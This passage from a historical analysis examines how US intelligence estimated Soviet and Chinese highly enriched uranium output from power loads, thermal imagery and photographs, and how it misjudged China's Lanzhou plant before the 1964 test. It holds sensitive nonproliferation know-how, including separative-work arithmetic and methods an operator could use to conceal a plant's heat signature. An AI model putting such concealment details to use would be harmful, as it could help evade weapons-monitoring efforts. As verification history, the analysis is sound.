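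Even a perfect balance would not show what the unexplained power was used for. It would include the consumption of any unreported arms factory or expanded aluminium smelter, and in the Urals it would combine the consumption of the three atomic sites. The method was most useful for checking estimates for individual sites and for showing when a region had more power than its known industry could explain.

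### The 1961 search in the Urals

In 1961 American officials asked the National Photographic Interpretation Center to look for significant new industries that might account for the large power capacity of the Urals. The search area ran from Sverdlovsk about 50 miles south to Verkhniy Ufaley. The interpreters compared new satellite photographs with older ones taken from aircraft, and also used published and secret reports.

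They found no significant new industry and called the search fruitless. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the search area lies between Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk, where the satellite could photograph the ground only through a few openings in heavy cloud. Farther north, the area between Nizhnyaya Tura and Verkh-Neyvinsk was entirely under cloud.

The power lines gave the interpreters a better lead than the buildings did. Two traces, probably of 110 kV lines, ran from different substations into a patch of cloud southwest of the small town of Arti. There were slight indications of a chemical industry nearby, but the available maps showed nothing that would need such a supply. The interpreters suggested that the power might serve some purpose missing from their sources. They recommended further study of Arti, Kyshtym and Bagaryak, where several traces met near what might be a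 large structure. Because a power line through a forest is long and has to start somewhere, an analyst can sometimes notice it even when the site it supplies is hidden.

Little of the regional total came from the photographs. In the study's table of some forty power stations, the National Photographic Interpretation Center marked only six capacities as estimates. Most of the others came from written sources, and the interpreters had no usable picture of many stations. Sometimes the photographs and written sources did not match. A Soviet publication reported that a very large substation at Nizhniy Tagil had gone into service in December 1960 and was receiving power from the Volga station, but the interpreters could see no new high-voltage line leading to it in the cloud-free areas. The power may have come over the two older lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Verkh-Neyvinsk, which passed close by.

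### Heat and steam

The heat a plant gives off can show whether it is running, which an ordinary photograph rarely does. More than 90% of a diffusion plant's electricity ends up as heat, which leaves through cooling towers or in water that flows into a river or lake. The gas also has to stay hot, typically above 70°C, or it would condense inside the equipment. The upper floors of the American plants were therefore very warm, and the buildings drew in outside air at ground level and blew it out through roof vents.

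Zhang and von Hippel tested whether civilian satellites could detect the heat from an enrichment plant. They had in mind a treaty to end the production of weapons material, under which outsiders would want to confirm that a known plant had shut down. In a thermal image of Portsmouth taken by the American satellite Landsat-5 in March 1994, the roofs of the three process buildings stood out clearly from the ground. They were much fainter in an image from February 1991, probably because of a brisk wind. Zhang and von Hippel estimated that a wind of 6 metres per second would cut the temperature difference between roof and air to about a third. The steam from the cooling towers was still visible that day, in both the thermal image and an ordinary one. Bernstein studied the same plant in more detail in *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites* (2001),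 and concluded that such images would very likely reveal a large operating diffusion plant during most of the year, in clear weather.

A satellite has to pick out a warm object from everything else in the same pixel, the smallest patch of ground its sensor can distinguish. Zhang and von Hippel give the condition, for surfaces that radiate equally well, as:

A × (T − T_b) ≥ A_p × ΔT

Here A is the area of the warm object, T its temperature, T_b the background temperature, A_p the area of a pixel and ΔT the smallest temperature difference the sensor can detect. Landsat-5 had pixels 120 metres across and could detect a difference of 0.5 to 1°C, so the right-hand side was about 7,000 to 14,000. The Portsmouth buildings filled several pixels, so the sensor could detect them even if their roofs were only slightly warm. A narrower building, such as the one at China's Lanzhou plant, fills only part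 of a pixel and has to be hotter to show up. ASTER, a sensor launched in December 1999, had smaller pixels and could detect a difference of 0.2°C, which lowered the right-hand side to about 1,600.

A diffusion plant holds so much gas that it takes two to three months to reach steady production of weapons-grade uranium. Landsat passed over every 16 days, so it would have had several chances in that time to image the plant in operation, depending on cloud cover.

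Steam is easier to see than a warm roof, but its visibility depends more on the weather. The plume from a cooling tower is visible until it has mixed with enough drier air for the droplets to evaporate. Zhang and von Hippel calculated that, at 20°C, one large tower would produce plumes of 50 to 500 metres at 80% humidity and 20 to 200 metres at 50%, depending on how still the air was. In a desert there may be hardly any visible plume. An operator could also get rid of the plume by mixing outside air into the tower, although the tower would then usually remove much less heat.

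Aerial and satellite images don't give a good figure for the load. The same plant at the same power can have a bright roof one day and a faint one the next, and heat at a large site may come from something other than the enrichment plant. A satellite photograph of the Tomsk complex from September 1971 shows steam in several huge cooling towers, but those towers almost certainly served the plutonium reactors. The diffusion plant there, like the other three Soviet ones, returned its cooling water directly to a river or lake, so it had no steam plume.

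Warm water also shows up in thermal images, but a big enough river can hide it. A plant that sheds 1,000 MW of heat and warms its cooling water by 15°C discharges about 16 cubic metres a second. Mixing that with 75 times as much river water, about 1,200 cubic metres a second, would reduce the rise to 0.2°C, the smallest ASTER could detect. The Yenisei at Krasnoyarsk carries several thousand. Zhang and von Hippel write that an operator could in theory hide the mixing by releasing the water through a long pipe with many holes, laid along the river bottom. The diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk discharged its water into two large artificial lakes, where hiding the heat would have been much harder.

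## From megawatts to kilograms of weapons uranium

The CIA had to convert megawatts into kilograms of uranium to use Reeves's figure of 1,000 MW for Verkh-Neyvinsk. According to Bukharin, the agency's analysts needed estimates of Soviet HEU and plutonium, and data on warhead designs, to judge the size of the Soviet arsenal. An error in the uranium estimate therefore affected the estimated number of bombs.

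### One year at 1,000 MW

A diffusion plant that draws 1,000 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 billion kWh. At 2,500 kWh per SWU, that is enough for about 3.5 million SWU. Making a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 190 SWU with 0.32% tails, so the plant produces about 18,400 kg in the year.

A more direct estimate uses the electricity needed per kilogram. The early Soviet diffusion process reportedly used about 600,000 kWh per kilogram of 90% enriched uranium. At that rate, the output would be 14,600 kg a year, about a fifth less than the previous estimate.

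The Soviet figure of 600,000 kWh per kilogram can also be converted to energy per SWU. The process reportedly took in 175 to 220 kg of natural uranium per kilogram of product and left 0.2 to 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails. By the separative work formula, a kilogram of product takes about 227 SWU at 0.2% tails and 193 SWU at 0.3%. The process therefore used 2,600 to 3,100 kWh per SWU, slightly higher than the usual figure for diffusion. The Soviet figure covers only the motors that drive the compressors. Cooling pumps, workshops and lighting would add to the load that an outsider measures.

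The table changes one assumption at a time in the 18,400 kg case.

| Assumption changed | 90% uranium in the year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18,400 kg |
| Load of 850 or 1,150 MW, the limits of Reeves's margin | 15,700 or 21,200 kg |
| Energy intensity of 1,900 or 3,100 kWh per SWU | 24,300 or 14,900 kg |
| Tails of 0.20% or 0.40% | 15,400 or 20,600 kg |
| Plant runs for 80% of the hours | 14,800 kg |
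| Plant starts up on 1 January and yields nothing for three months | 13,800 kg |
| A third of the separative work goes into reactor fuel | 12,300 kg |
| Feed is already enriched to 3.5% | about 49,000 kg |

A mature diffusion plant runs day and night, so its operating hours matter least to the estimate. The start date matters far more for a total over several years. Ten years at a steady 1,000 MW would give 184,000 kg of weapons uranium, but half that if the load had grown evenly from zero over that period.

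Some of these errors would partly cancel. If the load is uncertain by 15%, the tails change the answer by 15%, the energy intensity is uncertain by 25%, and these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(15² + 15² + 25²), or about 33%. Halving the error in the load would reduce that to 30%, while halving the error in the intensity would reduce it to 25%. Once Reeves had the load to within 15%, further work on power lines was less useful than learning how efficient the plant was.

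### Why efficiency was harder to estimate than power

Analysts could check the load from outside using several kinds of source, and comparing them could reveal a mistake in one. They had no similar check on energy intensity, which depends on how well the barriers separate the gas, how much energy the compressors waste and how much pressure the gas loses at each stage, because all of that equipment was indoors.

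The natural substitute was the efficiency of American plants, but Soviet plants might have differed because, as Lowenhaupt explained, Soviet engineers had developed their own designs.

Their equipment also changed from one building to the next. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, reconstructs Soviet enrichment from Russian plant histories and other published sources. He names ten models of diffusion machine in just three of the plants at Verkh-Neyvinsk (now Novouralsk). An analyst who knew only the total electrical load of the site would have needed an average efficiency for all the machines, weighted by how much power each used.

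Informants were unlikely to help, because Soviet managers guarded output figures even from their own staff. Bukharin quotes Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop at Ozersk, as saying that his workers did not know how much plutonium was in the boxes they sent out. When Gladyshev later became the plant's chief engineer, only the director knew the production plans. There is little reason to think the uranium plants were more open.

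### The estimates of 1954 and 1961

US intelligence agencies had little evidence about Soviet uranium enrichment before the U-2 flights. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954), a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) from February 1954, gives the agencies' agreed view. They believed that uranium-235 had lagged behind plutonium but did not know whether the Soviets had planned this or had run into technical trouble. They had "only meager evidence" on isotope separation and called the lack of evidence on separation capacity one of the most serious gaps in their knowledge of the programme. An earlier CIA paper, which projected the Soviet stockpile from mid-1953 to mid-1955, also reported "relatively large uncertainty" about uranium-235 capacity.

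To calculate the stockpile, the agencies considered several courses that the Soviets might have taken, each consistent with the evidence, and used an average value. The summary gives no quantity of uranium, but on that average, if the Soviets had put all their uranium-235 into one-megaton bombs, they would have had 12 at the end of 1953 and 80 by mid-1957. There was little evidence for these figures, which a reader who saw only the table of bombs could easily miss.

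*The Soviet Nuclear Program*, an online archive's summary of a declassified US estimate, puts total Soviet production by mid-1961 at the equivalent of 76,000 kg of weapon-grade uranium-235. The total was expected to reach about 285,000 kg by mid-1966. The summary does not name the original document, but its dates fit the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program (NIE 11-2-61)* (1961).

The same estimate lists two identified diffusion plants and a probable third near Lake Baikal. It also puts the Soviet supply of recoverable uranium at around 130,000 tonnes by the end of 1960, more than the programme needed. At 218 kg of natural uranium per kilogram of product, that would be enough for nearly 600,000 kg of weapons uranium, about eight times the American estimate, so the uranium supply provided only a very loose check on output.

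### Podvig's reconstruction

Podvig does not use electricity at all. He takes each plant's history, estimates its capacity in SWU per year at various dates, and adds up the work done. By the end of 1987 the total was about 400 million SWU. He then subtracts what went into other products:

| Use of the separative work | Million SWU |
| --- | --- |
| Power-reactor fuel for the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and Finland | 67 |
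| Enrichment for Western Europe | 40 |
| Naval and icebreaker fuel | 28.5 |
| Medium-enriched fuel for research reactors | 0.5 |
| Left for weapons-grade uranium | 264 |

He estimates that the Soviet Union used the 264 million SWU to produce 1,250 tonnes of 90% enriched uranium, plus or minus 120 tonnes. That is 211 SWU per kilogram, more than the 190 used above. He assumes average tails of 0.265% and feed that contained only 0.667% uranium-235 because the Soviets had already used it to make plutonium. An analyst who knew the 400 million SWU exactly but assumed that all of it went into weapons would have estimated about 1,900 tonnes, about 50% more.

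Two other figures support Podvig's total. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, then Russia's minister of atomic energy, said the 500 tonnes his country was offering to sell made up around 40% of its reserves, which implies reserves of about 1,250 tonnes. Mikhailov's figure would have left out uranium the Soviets had already used up, so the comparison is not exact. Podvig also calculates that making the Soviet plutonium stock left about 280,000 tonnes of used uranium, which is about how much feed his estimate needs.

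The margin of error applies to the whole period up to 1988, by which time centrifuges had done about 70% of the separative work. The 1950s contributed very little to the total, so estimates for that decade could be further off. For Novouralsk, Podvig starts from a report that the first plant initially made 0.178 kg of 75% uranium a day. That is about 65 kg a year, which takes roughly 10,000 SWU at 0.3% tails. He then scales up using reports that a second plant increased the site's capacity sixfold and that the site eventually made 100 times as much as the first plant had in 1950. He also uses data on the productivity of individual machines. If the 1950 figure is wrong, some of the later ones may be too.

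### The estimates against the reconstruction

Podvig gives no running total for 1961 or 1966, but his capacity figures allow a rough estimate, assuming that each plant ran at full capacity and grew steadily between the dates he gives. For instance, Novouralsk reached 0.9 million SWU per year at the end of 1957 and 1.8 million in 1962, so its estimated capacity in mid-1961 is about 1.6 million. The table gives the rounded totals, using 193 SWU per kilogram to match Podvig's assumption that diffusion plants left 0.3% uranium-235 in their tails.

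| | To mid-1961 | To mid-1966 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novouralsk (Verkh-Neyvinsk) | 6.4 million SWU | 16.0 million SWU |
| Seversk (Tomsk) | 5.2 million SWU | 11.7 million SWU |
| Angarsk (near Lake Baikal) | 1.6 million SWU | 8.5 million SWU |
| Zelenogorsk | None | 2.2 million SWU |
| Total | 13.1 million SWU | 38.5 million SWU |
| As 90% uranium | about 68,000 kg | about 199,000 kg |
| US estimate of 1961 | 76,000 kg | 285,000 kg (forecast) |

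By this calculation, the American estimate for mid-1961 was about 12% too high. Moving the dates when the plants reached full capacity by about half a year, and using either 193 or 211 SWU per kilogram, gives a range of 60,000 to 74,000 kg. The American estimate is slightly above that range, but it was good considering how little the agencies had known in 1954.

The comparison also depends on what the agencies meant by "weapon-grade U-235". If they were counting kilograms of enriched uranium, the numbers are comparable apart from small differences in enrichment. If they were counting only the uranium-235 in it, 76,000 kg would equal about 84,000 kg of 90% enriched uranium, and the estimate would be about 24% too high.

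The forecast for 1966 was much further off, at about 43% above the total in the table. The same variations give a range of 175,000 to 215,000 kg for that total, and the forecast was a third to three-fifths above it. The agencies expected the Soviets to make 209,000 kg in five years, which takes an average of about 8 million SWU a year. By Podvig's account, capacity was about 3.7 million SWU a year at the start of that period and still only about 7 million at the end.

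Part of the difference may come from Zelenogorsk, a fourth plant that started up in October 1962 but reached full capacity only in 1970. The agencies may have expected new plants to grow faster, or old ones to improve faster, than they did. Centrifuges can't explain the gap, since the Soviets only began adding them on a large scale in 1964 and they account for about 1 million of the 38.5 million SWU. Fuel for the early nuclear submarines would widen the gap slightly. Podvig's figures imply that the first reactor cores for the 55 first-generation boats took about 1.3 million SWU.

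### The 1954 estimate

The 1954 NIE is harder to check because it gives numbers of bombs rather than kilograms of uranium. The same arithmetic gives about 570 kg of 90% uranium by the end of 1953 and about 15,000 kg by mid-1957. Divided by the agencies' estimates of 12 and 80 bombs, these amounts come to less than 50 kg per bomb at the first date and nearly 190 kg at the second, for the same kind of bomb.

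The figure for 1953 was almost certainly too high. Fissioning every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 17 kilotons, and the agencies believed that nearly all the energy of these bombs came from fission. Twelve one-megaton bombs would therefore have needed about 700 kg of uranium-235 even if all of it had fissioned, and real bombs fission only part of their uranium. Even if Podvig's early capacities were wrong by half, the estimate would still be too high.

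The agencies also underestimated the growth rate. They expected the supply of uranium-235 to increase less than sevenfold in three and a half years, while the reconstruction suggests it increased twenty to thirty times. The Soviets started from a very small base. In its first years, the plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk could not make weapons-grade uranium and had to send its 75% enriched product to an electromagnetic plant at Lesnoy for final enrichment. Lesnoy was the site near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose Reeves could not identify from its power supply.

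### Verkh-Neyvinsk by itself

Despite the agreement for 1961, the figures differ widely for the one plant whose load the CIA had worked out in detail. Reeves's photograph dated from between mid-1957 and July 1958, and Podvig puts the plant's capacity at the end of 1957 at 0.9 million SWU per year. If the plant drew 1,000 MW all year, it used about 9,700 kWh per SWU, about four times the usual figure for diffusion. The U-2 photographs of July 1959 implied a load of about 910 MW. Capacity would have been about 1.2 million SWU per year by then, which still gives about 6,600 kWh per SWU.

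Neither number fits the 600,000 kWh per kilogram reported for the early Soviet process. At 3,100 kWh per SWU, a plant with a capacity of 0.9 to 1.2 million SWU per year would draw about 320 to 425 MW, less than the 450 MW or more that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station alone could have sent to the site.

There are several ways to reconcile these figures:

- The early machines may have been much less efficient than 600,000 kWh per kilogram suggests. Podvig reports that upgrades between 1958 and 1962 doubled the output of the site's diffusion plants, which would make sense if the original equipment was poor.
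- Podvig may have underestimated the capacity in the 1950s, since he built it up from a few reported ratios.
- The load may have been lower than the CIA thought, since both of its estimates rested largely on lines and generators.
- Some of the power may have gone to other uses at the site, though it is hard to see these taking more than half.

Inefficient early machines seem the most likely cause of most of the gap, because the CIA's load figure had better support than the other two numbers. Whatever the cause, an analyst assuming 2,500 kWh per SWU would have credited Verkh-Neyvinsk with about 18,000 kg of weapons uranium a year, while Podvig's estimate of the plant's capacity at the end of 1957 allows only about 4,700 kg.

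The agencies do not seem to have made that mistake in 1961. At 910 MW and the usual diffusion efficiency, Verkh-Neyvinsk alone would have made about 58,000 kg between the start of 1958 and mid-1961. The Tomsk plant, at the 330 MW suggested by its size, would have added about 23,000 kg after the U-2 flight in August 1957. Together they would have made more than the agencies' estimate of 76,000 kg, even without Angarsk or Verkh-Neyvinsk's output before 1958. The agencies must therefore have assumed less efficient plants, lower loads or both.

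## Power-hungry plants that were missed or misjudged

The United States found China's first enrichment plant in September 1959, when the building was nearly finished but had no electricity. Over the next five years American analysts studied its power lines, its transformers and the dam that China was building to power it. They concluded that the plant could not make weapons-grade uranium before 1966 and that China's first bomb would contain plutonium. The CIA still described the plant as "only partially complete" on 15 October 1964, the day before China exploded a uranium bomb.

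The plant used gaseous diffusion, which is hard to hide because it takes so much power, and the analysts knew exactly where it was. Electricity use should have revealed a bomb programme there if it could do so anywhere outside the Soviet Union.

### A building without electricity

China started building the plant in 1958 on a bank of the Yellow River at Lanzhou, which American documents of the time spell Lanchou. Soviet experts helped until August 1960, when Moscow withdrew them. After that, Washington's main evidence was a few photographs.

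| Date of photographs | What they showed | What the analysts concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 1959 | A building about 2,000 feet long, no power supply | Possibly a diffusion plant |
| February 1962 | Still no sign of a power supply; work on the nearby dam had stalled | No weapons-grade uranium before 1965 |
| March and June 1963 | A substation, two power lines, 2 of a probable 38 transformers | Not before 1966, more likely 1968–69 |
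| September 1963 | A plant that looked complete | Not operating |

The first two conclusions come from the U.S. intelligence community's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (an NIE from April 1962), and the third from its *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (July 1963).

In 1962 the agencies reasonably gave the missing power supply a lot of weight, since a diffusion plant can't run without electricity. They expected the power to come from a hydroelectric station about 15 nautical miles upstream, which the Chinese had hoped to open in 1960. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's brief *Yen-kuo Hsia Hydroelectric Power Plant, China* (June 1963) reported no change in the generator hall and no sign of water passing through that part of the dam, so the station was probably not generating power.

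But the plant did not have to wait for the dam, because the two power lines ran to a thermal power station in the city of Lanzhou. By mid-1963 one line appeared to be complete. The agencies saw this and wrote that "some power is available".

*Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex*, an unsourced web summary from the Federation of American Scientists, gives more detail on the American reasoning. It puts the thermal station at 200 to 250 MW. Analysts judged from the capacity of the plant's transformers and the station's apparent spare power that about 100 MW could reach the plant. The cooling towers and the size of the building were consistent with that figure. The building measured roughly 1,900 by 150 feet, or about 2.6 hectares. At the two rates for the American plant at Portsmouth, 2.6 and 6 kilowatts per square metre, it would draw between 70 and 160 MW.

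By the summer of 1963 the analysts had a decent estimate, supported by several kinds of evidence, of the most power the plant could draw, but they did not know whether it was drawing any. The cooling towers had not appeared to be running in March. If the 38 transformers shared 100 MW equally, the two in place could carry about 5 MW, enough to test a few stages but far too little to run the whole cascade.

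The agencies seem to have taken the two transformers as a sign that the plant was years from finished. But the transformers could equally have meant that the last stage of construction had begun, because crews can install them quickly once they arrive. When a U-2 photographed Lanzhou again in September, the plant looked complete from the outside and ready to start. Zhang (2017), in *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China*, gives 14 January 1964 as the day it began producing 90% enriched uranium. That was seven months after the photographs showing two transformers, and at least two years before the earliest date the agencies thought possible.

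### The expectation of plutonium

The agencies also discounted Lanzhou because they expected China to produce plutonium first. The countries that had already tested nuclear weapons had begun with plutonium, and in 1962 the evidence seemed to suggest that China would too. With Soviet help, the Chinese had been building a plant to make natural uranium metal, which the agencies took as a strong sign that China intended to fuel a plutonium reactor.

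The agencies worked out a timetable from that one plant. If it made 30 tonnes of metal a month, as they thought an early Soviet plant had, it could have filled a 200-tonne reactor by about September 1961. The reactor could have reached full power early in 1962 and yielded enough plutonium for a test a year later. The agencies had not found such a reactor, and they said they doubted that China would keep to this schedule.

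In 1963 photographs revealed a guarded site at Pao-t'ou (now Baotou) in Inner Mongolia, which the agencies believed held a small air-cooled plutonium reactor of about 30 MW. They calculated that it could not have started before early 1962. The fuel would then have needed a year of irradiation, and the Chinese would have needed another 9 to 12 months to cool it, extract the plutonium and build a device. That made early 1964 the earliest date for a test, and late 1964 or 1965 more likely. The reactor would supply enough plutonium for one or two crude weapons a year. Because China might have another reactor they had not found, the agencies could not rule out a test at any time.

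China had in fact put uranium first. According to Zhang (2011), in *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks*, the government delayed its plutonium reactor at Jiuquan to finish Lanzhou. The Jiuquan reactor started in October 1966, and China did not test a plutonium bomb until December 1968. Zhang adds that the Americans wrongly thought the Pao-t'ou reactor was for plutonium production.

### Counting stages from the floor area

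The agencies' case against Lanzhou rested on the building's small size as well as its power supply. According to FAS, American analysts judged that the building could hold about 1,800 stages and that weapons-grade uranium needed about 4,000. The agencies therefore expected the Chinese to put up a second building in an empty area inside the fence, where they thought they could see some sign of work starting in 1963.

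The arithmetic behind this is sound as far as it goes. If 4,000 stages take uranium from tails of 0.3% to a product of 93%, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 rises by a factor of about 4,400 across the plant, or 0.21% per stage. A perfect diffusion stage raises it by 0.43%, so the analysts' numbers imply stages about half as good as perfect. With 1,800 of those stages, the ratio would rise by a factor of only about 44, and the product would reach roughly 12% with tails of 0.3%, or 18% with tails of 0.5%. To reach 90% in a single pass with tails of 0.5%, all 1,800 stages would have to perform at about 97% of the theoretical limit, which no real plant could manage.

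Two assumptions in this calculation could have been wrong. The first was the number of stages. Fitting 1,800 stages in that building gives each one about 15 square metres. But machines near the top of a cascade can be much smaller than those near the feed, so a building can hold more stages than an average figure suggests. The analysts may have allowed for this, though no photograph could have shown them the machines' sizes.

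The other assumption was that the gas goes through the plant only once. An operator can collect the partly enriched product, empty the plant and feed the product back in. Going from natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 multiplies the isotope ratio by about 1,260. Two passes at a factor of 44 would just cover that if the plant wasted nothing, and three would cover it more comfortably. Repeated passes take time, since the plant has to settle down after each refilling, and they waste some of the separative work, but they could still be worthwhile for a country that wanted one bomb soon.

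Zhang does not explain how the plant reached 90%, so it is hard to say which assumption failed. The State Department's intelligence chief, Thomas Hughes, later wrote that "most but not all" of the American experts who studied the problem at the time thought the single building could not make weapons-grade uranium.

### The last two months before the test

In August 1964, satellite photographs showed that a site near Lop Nor, in the desert of western China, was almost certainly a nuclear test site. It had a 325-foot tower and instrument bunkers, and it could be ready in about two months. *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), a special estimate by the U.S. intelligence community dated 26 August, admitted that it would be odd to prepare a test site without a bomb nearly ready to test. The estimate still concluded that China would probably not test a bomb until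 after the end of the year, because it would not have enough plutonium or enriched uranium.

To explain the mismatch, the agencies argued that Chinese weapons projects often progressed unevenly, citing the "incomplete" diffusion plant at Lanzhou as one example. By then the plant had been making weapons-grade uranium for seven months, so the agencies were using their mistake about it as a reason to discount the evidence from the test site.

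The analysts then changed their minds, partly because of evidence about electricity, but that evidence came from the wrong site. Chamberlain (1964), in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a CIA memorandum of 15 October, reported that analysts had restudied the Pao-t'ou photographs and found that the reactor had adequate main and backup power circuits by March 1963. It might therefore have started earlier than the August estimate assumed. Work at Lop Nor was also essentially finished. Chamberlain concluded that a test could happen at any time and would certainly come within six to eight months.

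The analysts were right about the timing, but their reasoning about plutonium was wrong. The circuits showed that the Pao-t'ou reactor could have been running, and the rest of their conclusion came from their belief about what it was for. In the same memorandum, Chamberlain dismissed Lanzhou as a source of material for a test in the near future, although that plant had also had a substation and at least one apparently complete power line since mid-1963.

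### The debris and the search for an explanation

A bomb scatters its unused fuel into the air, so analysts can identify the fuel from the debris. After the test on 16 October, the US Air Force collected data indicating that the device had used highly enriched uranium. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the finding startled American officials, who did not know where the uranium had come from.

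Hughes (1964), in *The Chinese Test*, a memorandum to the Secretary of State dated 2 November, reported that experts had re-examined Lanzhou and found several ways it could have made the uranium on its own, assuming that it had started about a year before the test. Hughes called these explanations "feasible but only just feasible". Some needed more than twelve months, and others needed equipment that the buildings did not seem to have room for.

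Electricity did help in judging whether China had a second diffusion plant elsewhere, which would have solved the puzzle. The photographs did not cover enough of the country to rule one out, but Hughes noted that it would need about 100 MW, which was difficult to reconcile with what Washington knew about China's grid and power use. He was right to be sceptical, because China's second diffusion plant, at Heping in Sichuan, was not under construction until 1966.

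Hughes also considered whether the Soviet Union had supplied the uranium before the two countries fell out. He found this hard to imagine, because the Chinese had publicly accused the Soviets of refusing to give them a sample bomb. A country that gets its weapons uranium from another country needs no enrichment plant, so analysts would find nothing by studying its power supply.

Three weeks later the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) came closer to the answer in *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons* (1964). It thought Lanzhou was the likely source. It still believed the building held too few stages for ordinary operation, but pointed out that the Chinese could have used a batch process, which might yield some tens of kilograms a year.

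In December 1964 a U-2 with infrared sensors flew over Lanzhou and confirmed that the plant there was running. By then the plant had been making weapons-grade uranium for eleven months.

Even then the U.S. intelligence agencies did not believe that Lanzhou had done all the enrichment. In *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, issued in February 1965, they thought it most likely that the plant had partly enriched the uranium and that electromagnetic separators had finished the process.

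### Electromagnetic separation

The electromagnetic process works on one beam of atoms at a time. The operator heats a uranium compound into a vapour, strips electrons from the atoms to give them an electric charge, and uses a high voltage to fire them into a vacuum chamber between the poles of a large magnet. The magnetic field bends their path into a half circle. The radius of the half circle is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass, so uranium-238 follows a path about 0.6% wider than uranium-235 does. If the half circle is 2 metres across, the two beams land about 13 millimetres apart, in separate pockets.

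One pass through an electromagnetic separator can raise the enrichment a great deal. But each beam carries very little uranium, much of the vapour ends up on the chamber walls, and the magnets, pumps and high-voltage equipment all need power. The process therefore uses much more electricity than diffusion.

A plant that starts from partly enriched uranium has little separative work left to do, so it could be hidden even if it used a lot of electricity per SWU. If Lanzhou had supplied uranium at 15%, and the separators had enriched it to 90% while leaving 5% in their waste, the separative work formula gives about 11 SWU per kilogram of product, compared with about 190 from natural uranium. Zhang assumes that each of China's early fission tests used 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which would take about 230 SWU. At 25,000 kWh per SWU, ten times the usual diffusion figure, the separators would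 use about 5.7 million kWh, or a steady load of about 0.65 MW over a year.

| Possible hidden source | Steady load |
| --- | --- |
| A second diffusion building like the one at Lanzhou | about 100 MW |
| Electromagnetic separators making 20 kg a year from natural uranium | about 11 MW |
| Electromagnetic separators making 20 kg a year from 15% uranium | about 0.65 MW |
| Uranium from abroad | none |

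Hughes did not give a power figure for the electromagnetic process, but he wrote that such a facility "could go undetected", and the figures in the table may explain why. Washington knew enough about the Chinese grid to argue against the presence of a 100 MW load, but not enough to judge whether there was a load of less than 1 MW, which an ordinary factory might use.

The theory in the 1965 estimate fitted all the evidence, including the lack of any unexplained load. But Zhang's history says Lanzhou itself produced the 90% uranium and mentions no electromagnetic plant. The agencies still believed the building was too small, so they assumed a second plant made up the difference. That plant would have used so little power that the electrical evidence could not rule it out.

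### What 100 MW would have meant

If the agencies had decided in 1963 that Lanzhou was about to start, and had calculated its output from its power supply, they would have got the 350,000 SWU a year worked out earlier for 100 MW at the usual diffusion efficiency. Zhang assumes that Lanzhou left 0.5% uranium-235 in its tails in the early years, in which case a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium would have taken about 154 SWU. The estimate would therefore have been about 2,300 kg a year, enough for more than a hundred of the 20 kg devices.

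Zhang assumes 20,000 SWU a year for 1964 and 1965, which gives about 130 kg a year. He also cites Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the American wartime bomb project. Lapp looked at Oak Ridge's early experience and in 1971 published an estimate of 130 kg a year at start-up. The two figures are so close that they may not be independent.

| Basis | 90% uranium per year, 1964–65 |
| --- | --- |
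| US intelligence agencies, July 1963 | None |
| 100 MW at the usual diffusion efficiency | about 2,300 kg |
| DIA, November 1964, batch process | Some tens of kilograms |
| Zhang's capacity of 20,000 SWU a year | about 130 kg |

If Zhang is right, the estimate based on electricity use is about 17 times too high, the same kind of error as at Verkh-Neyvinsk but much larger. At the usual efficiency, producing 20,000 SWU a year would need a steady load of only about 6 MW. If the plant really drew 100 MW, it used nearly 44,000 kWh per SWU.

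The true load in 1964 was probably somewhere between those two numbers. Diffusion compressors must pump gas whether or not the barriers separate it well, so a new plant with poor barriers can use a lot of power and do little enrichment. Zhang reports from official Chinese history that a new type of barrier helped raise the plant's capacity after it opened, which supports this explanation. The plant may also have started with only some of its machines at full pressure.

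Later figures for Lanzhou fit the 100 MW much better. Western reports put the plant at 180,000 SWU a year by 1978 and about 300,000 in 1989, which at the usual efficiency would take about 51 and 86 MW. The transformers and cooling towers that the analysts measured in 1963 seem to have been a fair guide to the plant's eventual output, but a poor guide to its output in the first two years, the period Washington needed to know about.

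### Why the load went unnoticed

The Americans misjudged Lanzhou even though they had identified the site five years before the test and kept photographing it. The plant's possible load was also large compared with the local supply, since a draw of 100 MW would have taken 40 to 50% of the thermal station's output. Someone in the station's control room could hardly have missed a draw that size.

The United States had no one in that control room and no continuous record of the plant's electrical load. Its photographs were months apart, and in the gap between June 1963 and January 1964 the plant went from having two transformers to producing weapons-grade uranium. The existing power station also had spare capacity, so China could enrich uranium before the new dam began generating, and the dam's start-up was the wrong sign for analysts to wait for.

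If the plant had been unknown, its load could have passed for ordinary industry. An aluminium smelter typically uses about 15 to 20 kWh per kilogram of metal, so one making 50,000 tonnes a year needs about 100 MW. A large industrial city with its own power station is a good place to put a load of that size, and a regional total would not distinguish enrichment from smelting any better than it did in the Urals.

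At Lanzhou, though, the analysts had the right site, the right process and roughly the right maximum load. They misinterpreted the evidence, taking an unfinished power supply to mean a long delay and a building's floor area to mean a limit on enrichment, and they kept both interpretations when the plant looked complete in September 1963.

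## Why centrifuge plants barely show in electricity use

American analysts judged that about 100 MW could reach the diffusion plant at Lanzhou. A centrifuge plant that makes 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year can run on about 200 kilowatts (kW), and one with good modern machines would need about 27 kW. A load that small doesn't need its own high-voltage line and makes no visible difference to a town's electricity use.

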